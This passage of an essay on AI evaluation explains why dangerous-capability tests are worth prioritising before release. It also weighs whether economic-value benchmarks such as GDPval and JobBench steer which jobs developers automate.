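Some dangerous abilities overlap with paid work. Companies employ people to look for security flaws in their software, and an attacker needs much the same skills. But a survey would weight this work by what it contributes to the job. A small profession would get few items, even if a single successful attack could disrupt thousands of businesses.

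The formula for the value of a test shows why evaluators might still give such abilities priority. Suppose a developer expects to gain 100 from releasing a model that can't help with a serious attack and to cause a loss of 10,000 by releasing one that can, and thinks there is a 0.5% chance that its model can help. Without a test, releasing the model has an expected value of 49.5 (0.995 × 100 − 0.005 × 10,000). A perfect test raises this to 99.5, because the developer would release the model only if it was safe. The test is therefore worth 50, even though nobody would pay for the ability it measures.

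Professionals' knowledge is still useful here, but researchers have to ask them different questions. Biologists and security engineers could say which steps of an attack are hardest for a novice and how much difference it would make to get help with each step.

### Do benchmarks change what developers build?

JobBench's designers worry that benchmarks of economic value will steer AI developers towards replacing the workers whose tasks are tested. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes how this could happen. Developers adjust their training in response to scores, and investors direct money to high scorers, which makes high scores even more valuable. Developers seem to care a lot about some benchmarks. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

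This is evidence that developers pursue scores, but it doesn't show that a benchmark changes which jobs AI affects. Developers already have a strong reason to automate expensive work, because customers will pay for it. A benchmark of banking tasks may add little to that incentive. A benchmark could matter more for valuable work that is hard to train on, because its designers supply realistic tasks and a way to score them. For instance, training two small models on some of BankerToolBench's tasks greatly improved their scores on the rest.

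Patwardhan and colleagues argue that testing AI on valuable work gives early warning of its economic effects. Adoption and growth figures show such effects late, since technologies like electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. A capability test can show what AI is able to do before most employers use it. If models start to match professionals at bookkeeping, colleges could change their courses and governments could prepare help for bookkeepers before many of them lose their jobs.

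The warning helps only if those institutions act on it, and they may well be slower than the developers. A college might take years to redesign a course, while a developer can use the same benchmark to improve its next model. But declining to measure bookkeeping would only give bookkeepers less notice, because it wouldn't stop developers from automating the work.

The worry about GDPval and the hopes for JobBench both assume that benchmarks influence what developers build. If they have little influence, a benchmark of economic value does little harm, and one based on workers' wishes does little good. The more influence they have, the more the choice of tasks matters, and the stronger the case for letting workers take part in it.

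Benchmark designers can limit how much a benchmark steers AI development by publishing its scores and keeping its tasks private. OpenAI, for example, has kept most of GDPval's tasks private, which makes it harder to train on them directly. Colleges and governments still get the warning they need from the scores. The benchmark can still influence development, though, because investors can follow the scores and developers can pay professionals to write similar tasks.

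Researchers could also measure how much a benchmark steers AI development. They could randomly divide similar tasks from one occupation into two groups, publish one as a benchmark and keep the other secret. Faster progress on the published group would show that developers had trained on those particular tasks. To find out whether a benchmark draws effort towards a whole occupation, researchers would need to choose at random which occupations get a published benchmark, then compare progress in those occupations with progress in the rest.
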